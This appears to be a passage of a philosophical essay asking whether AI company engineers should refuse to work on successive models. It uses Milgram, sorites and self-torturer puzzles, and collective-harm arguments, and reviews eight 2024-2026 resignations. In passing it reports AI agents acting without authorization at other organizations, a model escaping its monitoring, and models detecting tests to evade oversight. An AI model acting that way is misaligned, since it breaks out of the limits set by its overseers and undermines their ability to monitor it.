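Teachers also had a learner who protested, loudly in most versions, and they were most likely to refuse when he asked to be let out. Engineers have no such contact during their workday with the people an AI model might harm. By October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, but most of its staff would learn of this from a colleague or a company announcement, possibly weeks later. Some colleagues do protest, and a few have resigned, but an engineer can keep working without hearing any of this, whereas a teacher could not avoid hearing the learner.

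The experimenter never stopped a session because the learner was suffering. AI companies have interrupted their own work when something went wrong, and this is probably the biggest difference in their favour. OpenAI expects its safety, security and research teams to pause an activity when the monitoring system raises its most serious kind of alert, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the larger decisions. How much independence the safety staff have is disputed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, reports the *Financial Times*' claim that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, and OpenAI's reply that the team still exists.

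These powers cover a training run or a release, and no one at a single company can end the whole sequence. A teacher who refused at 150 volts ended that learner's session. But if an engineer refuses, her company can give the work to someone else, and if the company refuses, its customers can go to a rival.

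## When no single step seems to matter

An engineer can know that her company sets thresholds and sometimes halts its own work, and still not know which model should be the last one she works on. If no model is much worse than the one before it, she may conclude that there is no particular model she should refuse to work on, and so never refuse. This argument is much older than AI, and philosophers call its general form the sorites paradox, from the Greek word for a heap.

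### One grain at a time

Ten thousand grains of sand can make a heap. If removing one grain never turned a heap into something that isn't one, then 9,999 grains could make a heap, and so could 9,998. After 9,995 steps, five grains could make a heap. Since 10,000 grains can make a heap and five can't, the claim about removing single grains, which philosophers call a tolerance principle, must be false.

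Philosophers widely agree that the tolerance principle is false, but they disagree about why. Elson (2016), in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, describes two views. Some philosophers think our use of the word "heap" has never set a minimum number of grains, so there is no fact about which grain makes the difference. Others think an exact minimum exists but we can't know it. On both views, the principle fails somewhere between 10,000 grains and five.

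A vague boundary is therefore still a boundary. Nobody can name the minute when day turns into night, but noon is not night. The paradox does show that we can't find such a boundary by comparing each step with the next, because any two neighbouring steps look alike.

Five grains don't make a heap, and adding one grain never makes a heap, so 10,000 grains don't make one either. The same reasoning also works backwards. An engineer who accepts the next model because it barely differs from the last could instead start from a model she would refuse to build and work back, one small difference at a time, until she had condemned the first model she ever worked on. Since the argument works equally well in both directions, it gives her no reason to prefer either conclusion.

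The problem arises only when adjacent steps differ in amount and nothing else. In Milgram's experiment, the learner asked to be let out at 150 volts, so a teacher who stopped there could say what had changed. A teacher who stopped at 165 volts could point only to a slightly stronger shock and the same demand again.

### The self-torturer

*The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) makes the problem of removing grains from a heap harder by adding a reward for each step. It describes a man who wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. The device's dial has settings from 0 (off) to 1,000. Once a week, he can leave the dial alone or turn it up by one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never turn it down.

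He can't feel any difference between neighbouring settings, though he can between settings that are far apart. Each week he may also try other settings before the dial goes back to where it was, so he can find out what the highest setting feels like before he takes any money. At 1,000, he would gladly return the $10 million to be rid of the device. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, points out that the pain can be that bad without being extreme at any one moment, because it will last for the rest of his life.

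The descriptions of the pain in this table are invented, but the pattern is Quinn's.

| Setting | Money so far | Pain | Compared with one setting lower | Compared with 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | None that he can feel | Better | Better |
| 250 | $2.5 million | A constant tingling | Better | Better |
| 500 | $5 million | An ache he can never forget | Better | About equal |
| 750 | $7.5 million | Pain that keeps him awake | Better | Worse |
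| 1,000 | $10 million | Pain that ruins his life | Better | Much worse |

He prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, but he also prefers 0 to 1,000, so his preferences form a circle. If he acts on his preference each week, he reaches 1,000 after a little over 19 years. If he could then pay back all the money and return to 0, he would accept, and because he still prefers 1 to 0, he would start again.

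The standard theory of rational choice does not allow circular preferences, so the man is irrational under that theory. Quinn thought this conclusion was too hasty. Most people would take $10,000 for a change they can't feel, most would refuse any sum for a life of agony, and neither preference seems foolish.

### Deciding in advance

Quinn argued that the man should choose a reasonable stopping point before he starts and keep to it. He can choose it by comparing settings far enough apart to feel different. Of the five settings in the table, 250 looks best.

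Quinn held that a person should still follow a reasonable strategy if he correctly anticipated the facts when he chose it, including facts about what he would later want. The man knew from the start that at 250 he would prefer 251, so that preference gives him no reason to change his plan to stop at 250.

If someone asks him why he stops at this step and not the next, he can answer that he chose it when he could see the whole dial, and that nothing unexpected has happened since. An engineer could say the same. She could still change her mind if she learned, for example, that a safeguard works much better than she had thought. But the next model being only slightly stronger would not be a reason, because she already knew it would be.

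But keeping to the plan costs the self-torturer $10,000 and spares him no pain he can feel. In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, Tenenbaum and Raffman (2012) imagine someone who plans to stop at setting 25 but stops at 26 instead. She has more money and feels no worse, so it is hard to see what she did wrong. The philosopher Michael Bratman had argued in 1999 that someone who abandons her plan should expect to continue to the last setting and regret it. Tenenbaum and Raffman see no reason for a rational person to expect that, since she knows that some later settings are acceptable and the last one is not.

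White's objection is stronger. A man who makes no plan and goes all the way to 1,000 has broken no plan, yet he has obviously gone wrong. Failing to plan doesn't fully explain his mistake, because another man who made no plan might happen to stop at a sensible setting and avoid the worst of it. White therefore proposes to judge the man by the plans that would have been reasonable at the start, whether or not he made one. This proposal suits the engineer's case well, since few people write down a limit before joining a company. Under it, she can't defend going on by saying she never set one.

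### Some steps must cost more than they pay

Another response is that at least one step is not worth taking. The man would give up more than $10 million to undo all 1,000 steps. If the total harm is the sum of the harms from each step, the average step does him more than $10,000 worth of harm, so at least one step does more harm than its payment makes up for.

Suppose, for example, that he would pay $20 × *n*² to be free of the pain at setting *n*. After *n* steps he is ahead by 10,000*n* − 20*n*² dollars. The step to setting 250 adds $9,980 worth of pain, slightly less than the $10,000 he receives for it, but the step to 251 adds $10,020 worth. He should therefore stop at 250, where he is $1.25 million ahead.

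Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997), in *Self torture and group beneficence*, argue that a change the man can't feel could still make him worse off. They propose a different test, in which he tries the settings many times in different orders and describes each as "slightly painful", "moderately painful" and so on. The lowest and highest settings feel different, so somewhere between them two neighbouring settings must differ at least slightly in how often he gives them a particular description. He might call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time and the next 4%. He should treat that as evidence that the higher setting hurts more.

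On this view, the reason to stop at a given step is that the next one does more harm than good, even if nobody can tell by comparing the two. The engineer couldn't calculate exactly where that happens, but she could stop telling herself that each model adds nothing to the danger, because if the whole series adds a great deal, the models in it must add something on average.

Tenenbaum and Raffman object that this gives strange results for single offers. Imagine a man whose back already hurts as much as setting 900 would. Someone makes him a one-time offer of $10,000 to take an injection that will worsen the pain by an amount he can't feel. By the formula above, the injection costs him about $36,000, so he should refuse. Most people would take the money and think him silly not to. This is the most serious objection to the answer, and White thinks that anyone who accepts that the man should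 refuse is denying there was ever a puzzle. But a defender could reply that people take the money because they are bad at weighing tiny additions to a lasting pain, and that the same error leads the self-torturer to the top setting.

Their other objection concerns risk. Suppose each cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer. Every choice to smoke is then the same as the last, so the standard theory implies that a smoker who enjoys each cigarette equally should either always smoke or never smoke. Smoking a few and then quitting would be irrational under this theory, which is hard to believe.

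The theory is easier to accept in the engineer's case. Suppose each new model carries a 2% risk of catastrophe, an invented figure. Over 20 models the risk is about 33%. If the models bring equal benefits and she thinks 20 of them are not worth a 33% risk, then on the standard theory one model is not worth a 2% risk. She may have thought the series was dangerous but the next model was harmless, when the next model's risk was already too high.

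### Projects without a finishing line

Tenenbaum and Raffman keep the intuition that each step is acceptable. They start from ordinary goals they call vague projects, such as writing a book. An author has to write on many occasions but doesn't have to write on any particular one. Reading one more newspaper article on a Sunday afternoon won't stop her from finishing the book, but always reading one more will.

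They argue that a vague project requires a person to do enough over the whole period, and permits her to work on it at a given moment even if something else would be better then. The self-torturer has two such projects, making enough money and living a life mostly free of pain. He fails at the first if he stops at once, and at the second if he never stops. In between, he may stop or go on. If he ends up at 1,000, his conduct as a whole is irrational, although no single turn of the dial was irrational.

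This differs from buying milk on a walk home past seven shops, where someone who passes the first six has to stop at the seventh. A vague project has no last point at which someone has to stop, so an engineer who waits for the model that she must refuse may never reach it. If a colleague asks why she is stopping at this model, she can say that she has to stop somewhere and is allowed to stop here.

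This account depends on the self-torturer knowing about the series. Tenenbaum and Raffman imagine one who forgets each earlier step and does not know that more offers will follow. He too ends up in agony, but he does not seem irrational, because each offer looked to him like the only one.

The main objection is that avoiding pain may not be a vague project. *Do we have Vague Projects?*, a 2016 blog post, treats the interest in avoiding pain as a matter of degree. A book is either finished or not, even if the line is blurred, but less pain is always better than more. If that is right, each turn of the dial makes the man's life slightly worse, and he has to ask again whether the money is worth it.

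Elson draws a similar distinction with a shepherd who wants to build a cairn, a heap of stones that marks a path, before nightfall. If the shepherd leaves it too late, he may as well do something else, because half a cairn is no use to him. The self-torturer who has gone too far still has reason to stop, because every further setting adds to his pain. Preventing harm from AI is more like avoiding pain than like building a cairn, so an engineer who thinks she should have stopped two models ago still has reason to stop now.

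### Good enough, even if the next is better

Chrisoula Andreou, a philosopher whose earlier work on the puzzle also relied on plans, has since developed a view that doesn't require the man's preferences to be orderly. In *Choosing Well*, Andreou (2023) argues that difficult choices can give even rational people disorderly preferences, and that people can still choose rationally when this happens. People compare options with one another, but they also sort them into categories such as poor, good and great. A rational person avoids ending up in a needlessly low category, even if she has to pass up something she prefers.

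The self-torturer prefers 251 to 250, but both are good outcomes and 1,000 is a terrible one. He can stop at 250 without making a mistake. If someone asks why he doesn't take one more step, he can agree that he would like to, but explain that he is already somewhere good and that always taking the step he prefers would lead him somewhere terrible. In *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, Portmore also argues that we could admit that advancing always satisfies the man's preferences best and still deny that he always ought to advance.

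An obvious objection is that "good" is as vague as "heap". If one more setting never turns a good outcome into a poor one, the paradox returns. Andreou can answer this if the man only has to stop while the outcome is still clearly good, without finding the exact point where it stops being good. Defenders of the standard theory will still ask why he should keep his circular preferences instead of correcting them, and the argument about average costs gives them some support.

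### An arbitrary place to stop

Of these answers, only the exact calculation picks out one setting as the right one, and nobody could do that calculation for a real case. The man still has a strong reason to stop somewhere in the middle of the dial, and he can act on it even though it doesn't single out one setting. He can pick 250 because it is a round number. If someone asks why he didn't pick 251, he can admit that 251 would also have done, and point out that the same question would then come up about 252.

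By the formula, the exact stopping point matters little. Stopping at 200 or 300 instead of the best setting, 250, leaves him $1.2 million ahead rather than $1.25 million, a loss of $50,000. Never stopping leaves him $10 million worse off than if he had never started. Someone who won't stop without a perfect reason to choose one setting over its neighbour is worrying about the small loss and ignoring the large one.

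This depends on the harm growing smoothly. Suppose instead that one setting, equally likely to be any from 201 to 300, would kill him. Continuing from 200 to 250 would then earn him another $500,000 at a 50% risk of death. He should stop at 200 or earlier, unless he values his life very little. Any stopping point short of the danger is still arbitrary, but stopping too late is now far worse than stopping too early. An engineer can't know which case she is in. A model that gains the last skill needed for a serious attack may look like a small advance on most tests, so she has a reason to choose an early stopping point.

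The engineer is also risking other people's safety. The self-torturer may trade his own comfort for money, but the people an AI model might harm have not agreed to the trade and do not receive her salary.

### A thousand torturers

The self-torturer turns every notch of the dial himself, whereas thousands of people build a frontier model. In *Reasons and persons*, Parfit (1984) gave the best-known example of harm that many people cause together in tiny amounts, now called the harmless torturers. At first, each of a thousand torturers has one victim and turns that victim's dial a thousand times. Each turn is too small to feel, but by the end the pain is severe. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the dials of all thousand victims by one notch. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes any victim feel noticeably worse.

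Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. Under either arrangement, each man turns a thousand notches and the thousand men together torture a thousand people, so it would be strange if dividing the work differently freed them of all blame.

But a torturer might ask what good it would do to refuse if the other 999 will press their buttons anyway. Kagan (2011) describes the general form of such cases, in which the result is bad if enough people act but no single act seems to make any difference. One reply extends the argument about harmful steps. Suppose a victim notices only every hundredth notch. A torturer who doesn't know how many others have pressed has a 1% chance of turning a notch the victim notices, and that notch brings a hundred notches' worth of pain. So on average he still causes each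 victim one notch's worth of pain. The reply fails if he knows the count is far from the next hundred.

In *What We Together Ought to Do*, Dietz accepts that members of a group can have reasons together, and that one member may then have a reason to do her part, but only if the others do theirs. But he argues that collective reasons to do good never change what an individual ought to do, though other collective reasons can. If he is right, a torturer whose refusal would help nobody needs some other reason to refuse, perhaps that he should not take part in torture.

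Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, connects the group's problem with poor self-control. She discusses people who, out of goodwill rather than selfishness, leave their share of a common effort to others. An engineer might similarly reason that her work adds almost nothing to the danger, while her salary could pay for a lot of charity. The man with the dial can excuse himself in a similar way each week, since one more setting adds almost nothing to his pain.

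Unlike the self-torturer, who controls every turn of his dial, each torturer controls only one of the 1,000 buttons. The engineer is in both positions. She may be right that her colleagues will finish the next model without her, but she still decides whether to work on the models after that. If refusing now would keep her from working on ten more models, she should count the difference between what her work would do across all ten and what a replacement's would.

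## Where employees of AI companies have stopped

Some employees of AI companies have already faced the engineer's choice and decided to stop. Packer found that Milgram's teachers were most likely to refuse at 150 volts, when the learner first asked to be let out. If the people who build AI also share a breakpoint, those who resign should tend to name the same kind of event. Eight people who left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind between 2024 and 2026 gave at least some of their reasons in public, which allows a rough check.

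### Eight resignations

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 and quit in April 2024 (Fortune, 2024). He told Vox that he had gradually lost trust in the company's leaders to handle very advanced AI responsibly. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling such systems, resigned the next month. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports a similar complaint, that the company had been neglecting safety for years. Both men describe a slow decline, and it is hard to find a single step that made them leave.

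Mrinank Sharma, who headed Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned on 9 February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril." Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) notes that he didn't specify why he was leaving. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. According to Tech Brew (2026), he also wrote of constant pressure to set aside what matters most, and planned to study poetry. His letter leaves open whether Anthropic did something he couldn't accept or he had simply had enough.

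Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, resigned the same week and gave much more specific reasons. She objected to OpenAI's plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. People tell the chatbot about their illnesses and relationships, and according to Scripps News, she argued that a business built on those confidences would have reasons to manipulate them. OpenAI had promised to label the advertisements and keep them from influencing answers, but Hitzig expected financial pressure to override that promise. A labelled advertisement next to an answer does little harm, but she left because she expected worse steps to follow.

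In March, Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of OpenAI's robotics team, resigned over its new partnership with the US Department of Defense. Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026) quotes her as saying she left on "principle". RTTNews' *OpenAI Robotics Engineer Resigns Over Pentagon AI Partnership* reports that her worries included domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

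Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, left over a similar deal, after a longer fight. His account, *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, describes how the company gave up its limits in stages. In 2018 it pledged to have no part in lethal autonomous weapons. In February 2025 Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said nothing about the principles had changed. Turner pointed out the contradiction in an internal channel and kept working at the company.

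In 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to allow "all lawful use" of their models. Turner wrote 25 pages of alternative contract terms and oversight rules. He also organized a petition asking Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to fight for limits. More than 250 colleagues signed it, according to his blog, turntrout. Google signed a deal that reportedly contained few restrictions. Turner writes that he then couldn't do any more work, and he left on 9 June. The deletion of the ban had troubled him in 2025, but he didn't quit until Google agreed to sell what the ban had covered.

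Of the eight, Jacob Coxon had the job most like our engineer's. He spent three years on pre-training, first at OpenAI and then, for four months, at Anthropic. He resigned on 8 September 2026 and accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* stresses that he criticised their safety work as too weak for the pressure the companies were under, not as fake.

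According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said that Anthropic had not compromised safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected the AI race to make it cut corners. He was also alarmed that models had become harder to monitor, partly because they can now detect when they are being tested. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) connects his resignation to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own abilities.

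He stated this as a limit in November. In an interview in The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026), he said that Anthropic should refuse to build models that can create their own successors, and accused it of planning to start as early as 2027. So he left before the step he feared most. Milgram's volunteer had also named the step he feared, saying he wouldn't give 450 volts, but he kept pressing the next switch until he got there.

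Coxon also left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there would have vested, since staff must stay six months. Axios contrasts him with earlier leavers, who had mostly worked for years and had presumably received their shares. He still owned shares in OpenAI. He called them "blood money" in November, at first defended keeping them, and a few days later promised to give their whole value to AI safety organizations. His case shows that someone can leave at a bad moment financially, at least if he has other shares to fall back on, but one case doesn't refute the idea that unvested pay keeps people from leaving.

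David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI became public in October 2026. He had spent three and a half years there, helped write its safety framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. His essay in *The Atlantic* criticized OpenAI's method of releasing a system, seeing what goes wrong and strengthening the safeguards, which the company calls iterative deployment.

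Robinson argued that this method makes failures practically certain, and that a company may not get another try after a bad enough one. In *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר*, its account of the essay, the Israeli newspaper Globes describes the two OpenAI incidents he relied on. The company improved its security after the Hugging Face breach. But in the September escape, its monitoring system only alerted staff, when it should also have blocked the model automatically.

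Robinson had doubts before he left OpenAI. Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* quotes a September post in which he said that the company was changing by the day but added, "I do not know whether we are changing fast enough." OpenAI responded to his essay by saying that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. It had done both that autumn, but Robinson still thought its habits were too dangerous.

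### What they had in common

In the table, each person appears once, under the main reason he or she gave.

| Main reason | Who gave it | What the person objected to |
|---|---|---|
| A particular new model | Nobody | |
| A changed company policy | Kalinowski, Turner | Military contracts |
| An incident | Nobody | Robinson cited incidents as evidence for a wider complaint |
| A product decision | Hitzig | Advertisements in ChatGPT |
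| A general judgment about the company or the race | Kokotajlo, Leike, Coxon, Robinson | Leaders, priorities, racing, a culture of trial and error |
| Left vague | Sharma | Difficulty in acting on values |

Two of these classifications are debatable. Robinson could go under incidents, since he relied on them heavily, and Coxon could go under new models, because he feared a kind of model that Anthropic had not yet built. If both were moved, the reasons would be spread almost evenly, and the general judgment would no longer stand out. Even then, no one in the table left because of a model that already existed.

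It is a little surprising that none of the eight pointed to a capability threshold, since one might expect thresholds to give staff an obvious moment to refuse. Coxon resigned a week after OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the highest level in its framework, yet he spoke of racing and self-improvement. Robinson had overseen 12 launches and objected to how the company handled all of them. Perhaps a threshold doesn't feel like a breakpoint to someone inside, because the company has already said what it will do there and then does it. Or eight people may just be too few to show a pattern.

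Hitzig, Kalinowski and Turner did stop at a definite event. In each case it was a company decision about how to use or sell its models, and had little to do with the models' abilities. This is the closest match to Packer's finding. A military contract can change whom an engineer's work affects even if the model stays the same. Similarly, the learner's demand at 150 volts changed the nature of the next shock, though it was only 15 volts stronger.

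The match is loose, however. Kalinowski and Turner left within about three months of each other, while the Pentagon was pressing several companies for the same thing, so both departures may stem from one dispute. Packer, by contrast, found the same peak in eight conditions. We also don't know how many of their colleagues thought the contracts were wrong but stayed. More than 250 people signed Turner's petition, and he is the only one of the eight employees discussed here who resigned over Google's deal.

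Kokotajlo, Leike, Coxon and Robinson look more like the man with the dial, who has to stop somewhere but has no particular reason to choose that setting. Kokotajlo lost trust gradually. Robinson could not easily say why the twelfth launch, rather than the eleventh, was the last he could accept, although the September escape probably influenced him, coming after OpenAI had supposedly fixed its defences. This doesn't make their decisions unreasonable, because a person can see that a company is heading somewhere terrible without being able to say which day that became clear.

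### People who share the warning and stay

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon's resignation post in a reply the same week. He puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, also reports his view that Anthropic has no plan yet for keeping superintelligent AI aligned and is not clearly on track to get one. He may be staying because he works on the problem that worries him, but this is an inference from his title. That reason would have applied less to Coxon, whose work made the models stronger.

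Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, also backed the warning, speaking for himself. He wrote that more senior employees are more concerned, and that researchers can only nudge AI systems towards better behaviour. He said companies continue anyway because of commercial pressure and the fear that less responsible competitors will get ahead. These reasons explain why companies continue, but not directly why he does. Still, the second is the usual argument for working at a careful company, and Coxon had described Anthropic's staff as believing that no rival will act as responsibly as they would, so they had better get there first.

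The largest group is the more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies who signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of July 2026. They include senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Nolan reports that they called for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. The request suits people who think quitting alone would achieve little because a rival would take over the work. They can want everybody to slow down and see no point in being the only one who does, like a torturer who would leave his button alone if the other 999 did.

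Signing is weak evidence of an employee's motives because it requires very little sacrifice compared with resigning. An employee who sincerely wants a coordinated slowdown would sign, but so would one who wants to keep a very good salary and feel better about it. Many people probably have both motives.

Others defend staying on the grounds that they can influence what the company does. Turner reports that when Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google, he hoped to help decide safety questions as they came up. Turner argues that the Pentagon contract tested this hope and that having people inside achieved nothing. He considers the contract the clearest case Google's AI project will ever face, and he asks when employees who cared about the limits would get even one binding provision if they couldn't get one then.

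It is a good question, but one contract can't settle it. Turner acknowledges that Hassabis may have averted something worse, and he is guessing when he says that Dean never threatened to resign. Influence over a military contract may also be a poor guide to influence over safety testing, where researchers know more than executives do. Nolan offers some evidence on the other side, writing that OpenAI and Anthropic paused training partly in response to mounting concern, of which the July letter was the most visible sign. But the companies paused after models broke into other organizations, and those break-ins would have alarmed them even without a letter.

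Robinson had tried to change OpenAI from within for longer than most. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*, he thought this was next to impossible because everything moved so fast. So people who agree about the danger disagree about what effect their staying has. Hubinger's estimate isn't unusual. Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when the question was about losing control of AI. That belief alone evidently doesn't make most people leave the companies.

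Sometimes the reason given for staying is much weaker. A blogger who writes as lovkush describes a party conversation with an Anthropic researcher whose job is to make models more capable. The researcher immediately agreed that AI could cause human extinction within a few decades, but defended the work by mentioning that customers pay for Anthropic's products and find them valuable. The blogger found this unconvincing and sensed that part of the researcher wanted to avoid the question. But the blogger admits to an extremely shaky memory of the conversation, and the researcher had not thought it worth the time to go through the standard arguments again, so it would be unfair to treat this as the best case for staying.

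### The people who said nothing

Packer knew what every teacher in his eight conditions did at each switch, including the ones who obeyed. For AI companies, we have accounts from a few people who left and chose to speak, out of thousands of staff. People who write a newspaper essay about leaving probably differ from those who leave quietly, perhaps in courage, savings, or how much they like public attention.

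From at least 2019 until the practice became public in May 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign lifelong agreements not to criticize the company if they wanted to keep shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign. Because of this requirement, the silence of others who left in those years does not indicate whether they had objections.

Many departures still come without a public explanation. Fortune names eight other researchers who left OpenAI around 2024, including co-founder John Schulman. Mint lists, without giving reasons, ten senior people who left the company in 2026 before Robinson, including its heads of ethics and safety systems. Kalinowski is on that list, and her reasons are known only because she posted them. Some of the others may have left for a better offer or a rest. If even three had left because of a particular model, the first row of the table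 would look very different.

The public record is probably lopsided as well. Suppose that 20 people quit over a military contract and another 20 quit because the latest model frightened them. Newspaper readers can easily understand an objection to a contract, but it is harder to explain to them why someone would quit over a model that scores two points higher than the last one. If five of the first group publish their reasons and only one of the second does, contracts will look five times as important as models. This bias would make definite events seem more common as reasons for quitting than they are, yet half of the eight people gave a general judgment instead. However, journalists like warnings about the end of the world, which biases the record in the opposite direction.

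Some employees have stopped without leaving. An engineer can decline a task, ask for a transfer from pre-training to safety work, or let a colleague take over the part that bothers her. Her manager may be the only other person who knows why. Milgram's experimenter would have recorded the refusal and the voltage at which it happened, but an AI company may record only a change of team.

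## Does gradual escalation excuse those who go on?

Most employees of AI companies have not resigned or refused a task. If a later model does great harm, some of the people who helped build it will probably say that every model looked so much like the last that they never saw where to stop. They would be admitting that they should have stopped, and asking for less blame.

In their discussion of Milgram in *Moralities of Everyday Life* (1982), the psychologists John Sabini and Maury Silver described how people get drawn in. The teacher's conduct goes from blameless to unforgivable a little at a time, and he can see that there must be a line somewhere but not where it is.

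This explains why people go on, but an explanation isn't yet an excuse. Jealousy may explain why a man slashed his rival's tyres, and he is still to blame for it. An excuse also needs a claim about blame, and the argument then runs like this:

1. A person is fully to blame for a wrong act only if she had a fair chance to see that it was wrong and to refuse.
2. In a graded series, there is no step at which it is easy to see this or to refuse.
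3. So a person who goes on to the end of a graded series is not fully to blame.

Few people would dispute the claim about a fair chance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers usually hold that a person can be blamed only if she had enough control over what she did and knew enough about it. *The Truth about Tracing* (Fischer and Tognazzini 2009) gives an example of each condition going unmet. A kleptomaniac who cannot resist the urge to steal lacks control. A guest who was never told that a party is a surprise, and mentions it to the man it is for, lacks knowledge.

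But the argument assumes that a fair chance to refuse is also an easy one. A night nurse who notices that a surgeon has prescribed ten times the usual dose may dread waking him, especially if he is known for shouting. She still has a fair chance to refuse, and she is to blame if she gives the dose, but we might judge her a little more gently because refusing is hard. Small steps could partly reduce blame in the same way, if they really make the wrong hard to see or refuse.

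### Thirty chances to refuse

Someone who does a terrible thing on impulse has one chance to reconsider, while the teacher in Milgram's experiment had up to 30. Suppose he had only a 5% chance at each switch of realizing that he should stop. If these chances were independent, he would have a 79% chance of realizing it at least once before the end. They probably weren't independent, since whatever kept him from realizing it at 210 volts, such as trust in the experimenter, was still there at 225. Even so, a person with many chances to stop seems to have less of an excuse than a person with one.

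Across the pooled versions of Milgram's experiment, more than half of the participants refused at some point. *Defying Unjust Authority* (Bocchiaro and Zimbardo, 2010) reports an experiment in which participants were ordered to make 15 increasingly hostile comments to another person as he failed at a task. Only 30% obeyed throughout. We can't infer that those who went on could have stopped just as easily, but these results count against the idea that gradual escalation hides the wrong from ordinary people.

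A better version of the excuse is that refusing gets harder as the reason to refuse gets stronger. At 30 volts, the teacher could stop easily, but he has no reason to. At 400 volts he has every reason to stop, but doing so means admitting that he has been hurting a man who begged him not to.

I think the growing difficulty of stopping deserves some weight, but not much, because the difficulty is mostly shame. A driver who hits a cyclist and doesn't stop finds it harder to turn back with every mile, and we can understand why. We still expect him to turn back, since the cyclist may be bleeding to death. The driver also caused the difficulty himself by not stopping at once.

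### Blame for an earlier choice

Sometimes a person can't see or help what she is doing by the time she does it. Philosophers then often look for an earlier choice that makes her responsible, a method they call tracing. In Fischer and Tognazzini's example, a guest gets drunk at a party, drives home and runs over a pedestrian. By then he may be too drunk to avoid the accident, but he is still responsible, because he could have drunk less and everybody knows that alcohol impairs driving.

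Tracing responsibility back to earlier choices weakens the excuse of gradual escalation. Suppose the engineer's standards have slipped so far that she no longer sees anything wrong with her work. She still chose to join the company, and to stay after the early releases, when her standards were intact.

Vargas (2005), in *The Trouble with Tracing*, objected that in many cases where we want to trace responsibility back to an earlier choice, the person couldn't have known then what it would lead to. His best-known case is Jeff, who at 15 decides to be rude because rude boys seem to do well with girls. The habit sticks, and decades later, as a manager, he lays off a group of long-serving employees without noticing how cruelly he does it. Jeff seems responsible for this, but no boy of 15 could have foreseen it. So, Vargas argued, we must give up tracing, revise our view of what a responsible person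 has to know, or accept that people are responsible less often than we suppose. The last option would help excuse the engineer.

Fischer and Tognazzini reply that Jeff only had to foresee that he would treat some people badly if he became a jerk, which a 15-year-old can do. He didn't have to foresee the layoffs. They also doubt that the case needs tracing, since even a habitual jerk can usually hold his tongue. In another of Vargas's cases, an excited uncle who has had a few beers throws his small niece into the air, as he always does, and drops her. Fischer and Tognazzini think it is enough that he could have known he might drop her, even though he couldn't have known that he would do so this time.

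Their reply fits the engineer well. When she joined in 2020, she couldn't have foreseen that six years later she would help train a model able to break into well-defended computers, but she could have foreseen that a company trying to build ever more capable AI would one day ask her to work on something dangerous, and that she might be used to such work by then.

Vargas had expected this reply, and suggested changing the story so that Jeff thinks he is becoming cool and doesn't see the bad side. Fischer and Tognazzini answer that he should still have expected to treat people badly. This seems too quick, because a boy who sincerely mistakes rudeness for confidence may have no idea that he is learning to hurt people. Shabo (2014), in *More Trouble with Tracing*, also doubts that redescribing the outcome solves the problem. Similarly, an engineer whose standards are loosening may sincerely think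 that she is becoming less naive about risk. How much she could have foreseen probably depends on whether anyone had warned her about this kind of drift.

Holly Smith's paper *Culpable Ignorance* (1983) is about people who are to blame for not knowing something. In her example, a doctor gives a newborn baby too much oxygen, which damages the baby's eyes. His medical journal had warned of the danger, but he hadn't read it. He was trying to help when he turned on the oxygen, so Smith asks whether he is to blame for the injury or only for not reading the journal.

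A colleague who also left the journal unread but happened to have no such patient that month was just as negligent as the doctor. If blame depends only on what a person controls, the two deserve the same amount, but the injured baby's parents would probably disagree. Flummer's *In Defense of Tracing* describes a proposal by the philosopher Matt King that avoids tracing. King thinks recklessness or negligence can explain the blame in every such case, so we would blame the drunk driver for recklessly drinking before a drive. Flummer thinks we still need tracing.

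On either view, ignorance wouldn't excuse an engineer who skips her company's safety reports because they would spoil her week, though it could affect how much we blame her. If tracing works, she may be to blame for the harm the reports would have warned her of. If King is right, she is to blame for not finding out, and just as much whether the model turns out harmless or disastrous.

Most of Milgram's obedient teachers are a simpler case. They heard the learner scream and argued with the experimenter about it, so they knew roughly what they were doing. We can find them responsible for pressing the last switch without tracing that responsibility back to their decision to press the first.

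### What Burger's participants said

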